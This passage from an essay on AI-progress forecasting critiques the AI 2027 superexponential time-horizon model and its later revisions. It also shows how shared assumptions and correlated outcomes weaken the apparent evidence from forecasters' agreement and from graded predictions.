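Other recorded forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. A supplement forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person.

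One version of the forecast extended METR's 80% horizon until it reached the length the team thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland put that at 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months. The model gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

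H₀ is the starting horizon (15 minutes), T₀ is the time the first doubling takes (4.5 months), α is the fraction by which the doubling time shrinks at each doubling (0.1), and t is the number of months since the start. The table compares this curve with one whose doubling time is constant and one whose doubling time grows by 10% at each doubling.

| Months after the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
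|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours | 18 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours | 39 hours |

The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve always becomes infinite after T₀/α, or 45 months. The first doubling takes 4.5 months (T₀) and each later one takes 10% (α) less time than the one before, so the endless series of doublings takes 45 months in total. This total doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so the horizon would become infinite on the same date even if it started at a nanosecond.

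After a year, the three curves are too close together to distinguish with noisy data. The best measured horizon on 20 April 2026, about twelve and a half months after the scenario came out, was 1.5 hours, which matches the slowest curve. Less than three weeks later, Mythos was above all three curves. METR had also changed its task suite since the 15-minute estimate.

titotal also objected to the number of adjustable parameters. With the model's extra allowance for AI speeding up research, the full curve had at least six, but METR had data for only 11 AI systems. Even three parameters were too many to settle the forecast. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that matched the data almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. In a further example, six plausible stories about the same data put the superhuman coder anywhere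 from less than a year away to never.

The model also fit the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%.

The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and traced the poor match with the past to a bug that even a weak backtest would have caught. Fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together with corrections from another critic and the team itself, the fix moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The corrected superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, but the team admitted that this was partly luck, because nobody had checked it against the past before publication.

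The team agreed that many curves fit the data but argued that the model was still worth using because the alternative was intuition alone. It also defended the superexponential curve, arguing that doubling the horizon gets easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume that the first doubling takes longer. That answers the nanosecond example but doesn't support the 10% figure.

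### From 2028 to 2050

The team's next model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), kept the disputed assumption in a different form. It forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as much progress in effective compute as the previous one. The time horizon's growth is superexponential if d is below 1 and slows down if d is above 1.

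METR's note on the limits of time horizons reports that changing d, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. As a simplified example, suppose the automated coder needs an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, and the current horizon is 1.5 hours, so 10.4 doublings remain. If the first doubling takes four months, all of them together take 27 months with d = 0.9, 42 months with d = 1 and 68 months with d = 1.1. In the full model, the gap widens further if compute growth slows in the 2030s, because progress towards a late milestone then slows too.

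The main argument for a d below 1 is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. To reach infinity in a finite time, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense and notes that AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from than of short ones. Even if the argument is right, growth could speed up when the horizon reaches ten hours or only when it reaches ten years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that disagreement on this point can lead to vastly different predictions. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

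Kwa's simpler model leaves out time horizons and cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the rest, so AI multiplies the effect of their labour by 1/(1 − f). The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Removing d makes the forecast less fragile, but the date still depends on how quickly further software improvements get harder and how much automation each improvement brings. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses.

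### Grading reality against the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a result expected after 12 months would take about 18. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

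The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters averaged the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters considered these higher figures less informative, but they were grading their own work. All these averages are below 100%, so the conclusion that the scenario was too fast for 2025 is more reliable than any particular percentage. Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's records of real work.

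One measure, the speed of AI research, gives the opposite result. After METR's investigation at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had forecast for five months later. This calculation relies on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. Reality could be behind the scenario on benchmarks and revenue but ahead of it on research speed, though the data on benchmarks and revenue are better documented.

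The forecasters also keep revising their dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of new models and partly because he had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In November, the whole team predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Frequent updates are sensible, but they make scoring harder, because the last forecast before an event nearly always looks good. A fair comparison uses forecasts made the same length of time before the outcome, such as one year.

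### How many witnesses there are

Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached it separately. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of researchers whose warnings became much more urgent in late 2026, and calls METR's Anthropic report the most influential new evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several forecasters who revised their dates in response to the report. He agrees that the dates should be earlier but argues that the forecasters should have changed them months before, based on information the companies had already released. The people who shortened their forecasts that week were mostly responding to this one report, so an error in it would affect them all.

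The models are also related. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff uses a method from an earlier report by Cotra to estimate the necessary training compute, and the AI 2027 team took many of its modelling choices from Davidson. Kwa based his model on the team's and drew his parameter values partly from other timeline models. He found that the conclusions of the team's more complex model still held in his simpler one, but two related models could share a wrong assumption.

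Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they say that this agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. Although the methods differ, survey respondents, traders and modellers all see the same new systems and charts. Sarma and colleagues also say that the methods share significant limitations and that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

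Disagreement among experts helps to estimate their individual errors, but the error they all share can be measured only against outcomes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Suppose each forecast contains an error that all the experts share and a separate individual error, both with a standard deviation of one doubling. A single expert is then typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, and even the average of 100 experts by a factor of 2.

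### Why ten questions can be about one test

Outcomes are also related to one another. Suppose a forecaster gives median scores for ten benchmarks at the end of a year. If the medians are well calibrated, each score has a 50% chance of exceeding its median. Suppose also that all ten scores depend on whether a new training method arrives that year, and that the chance of this is 50%. Each score then has a 95% chance of exceeding its median if the method arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

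| Results above the median | Chance if the questions are independent | Chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 1% | 46% |
| 2 to 8 | 98% | 9% |
| 0 or 1 | 1% | 46% |

Because the ten questions share a cause, any two of the results have a correlation of 0.81, so the effective sample size is 1.2. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets at least nine misses in the same direction in about nine years out of ten, so nine such misses are weak evidence of bias. They would be strong evidence if the questions were independent.

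Organised surveys have the same problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, scores forecasts from a survey designed to track something like the AI 2027 worldview. Questions chosen this way are useful for testing that view, but they are likely to depend on many of the same developments.

Asking ten more questions about the same year would hardly help. Asking ten questions about each of five years would provide about six independent tests in this example, if each year's surprise were unrelated to the last. Even six is optimistic, because a new training method can affect progress for several years. By the same reasoning, AI 2027's many predictions for 2025 and the expert panel's forecasts for 2026 are closer to two tests than to dozens.
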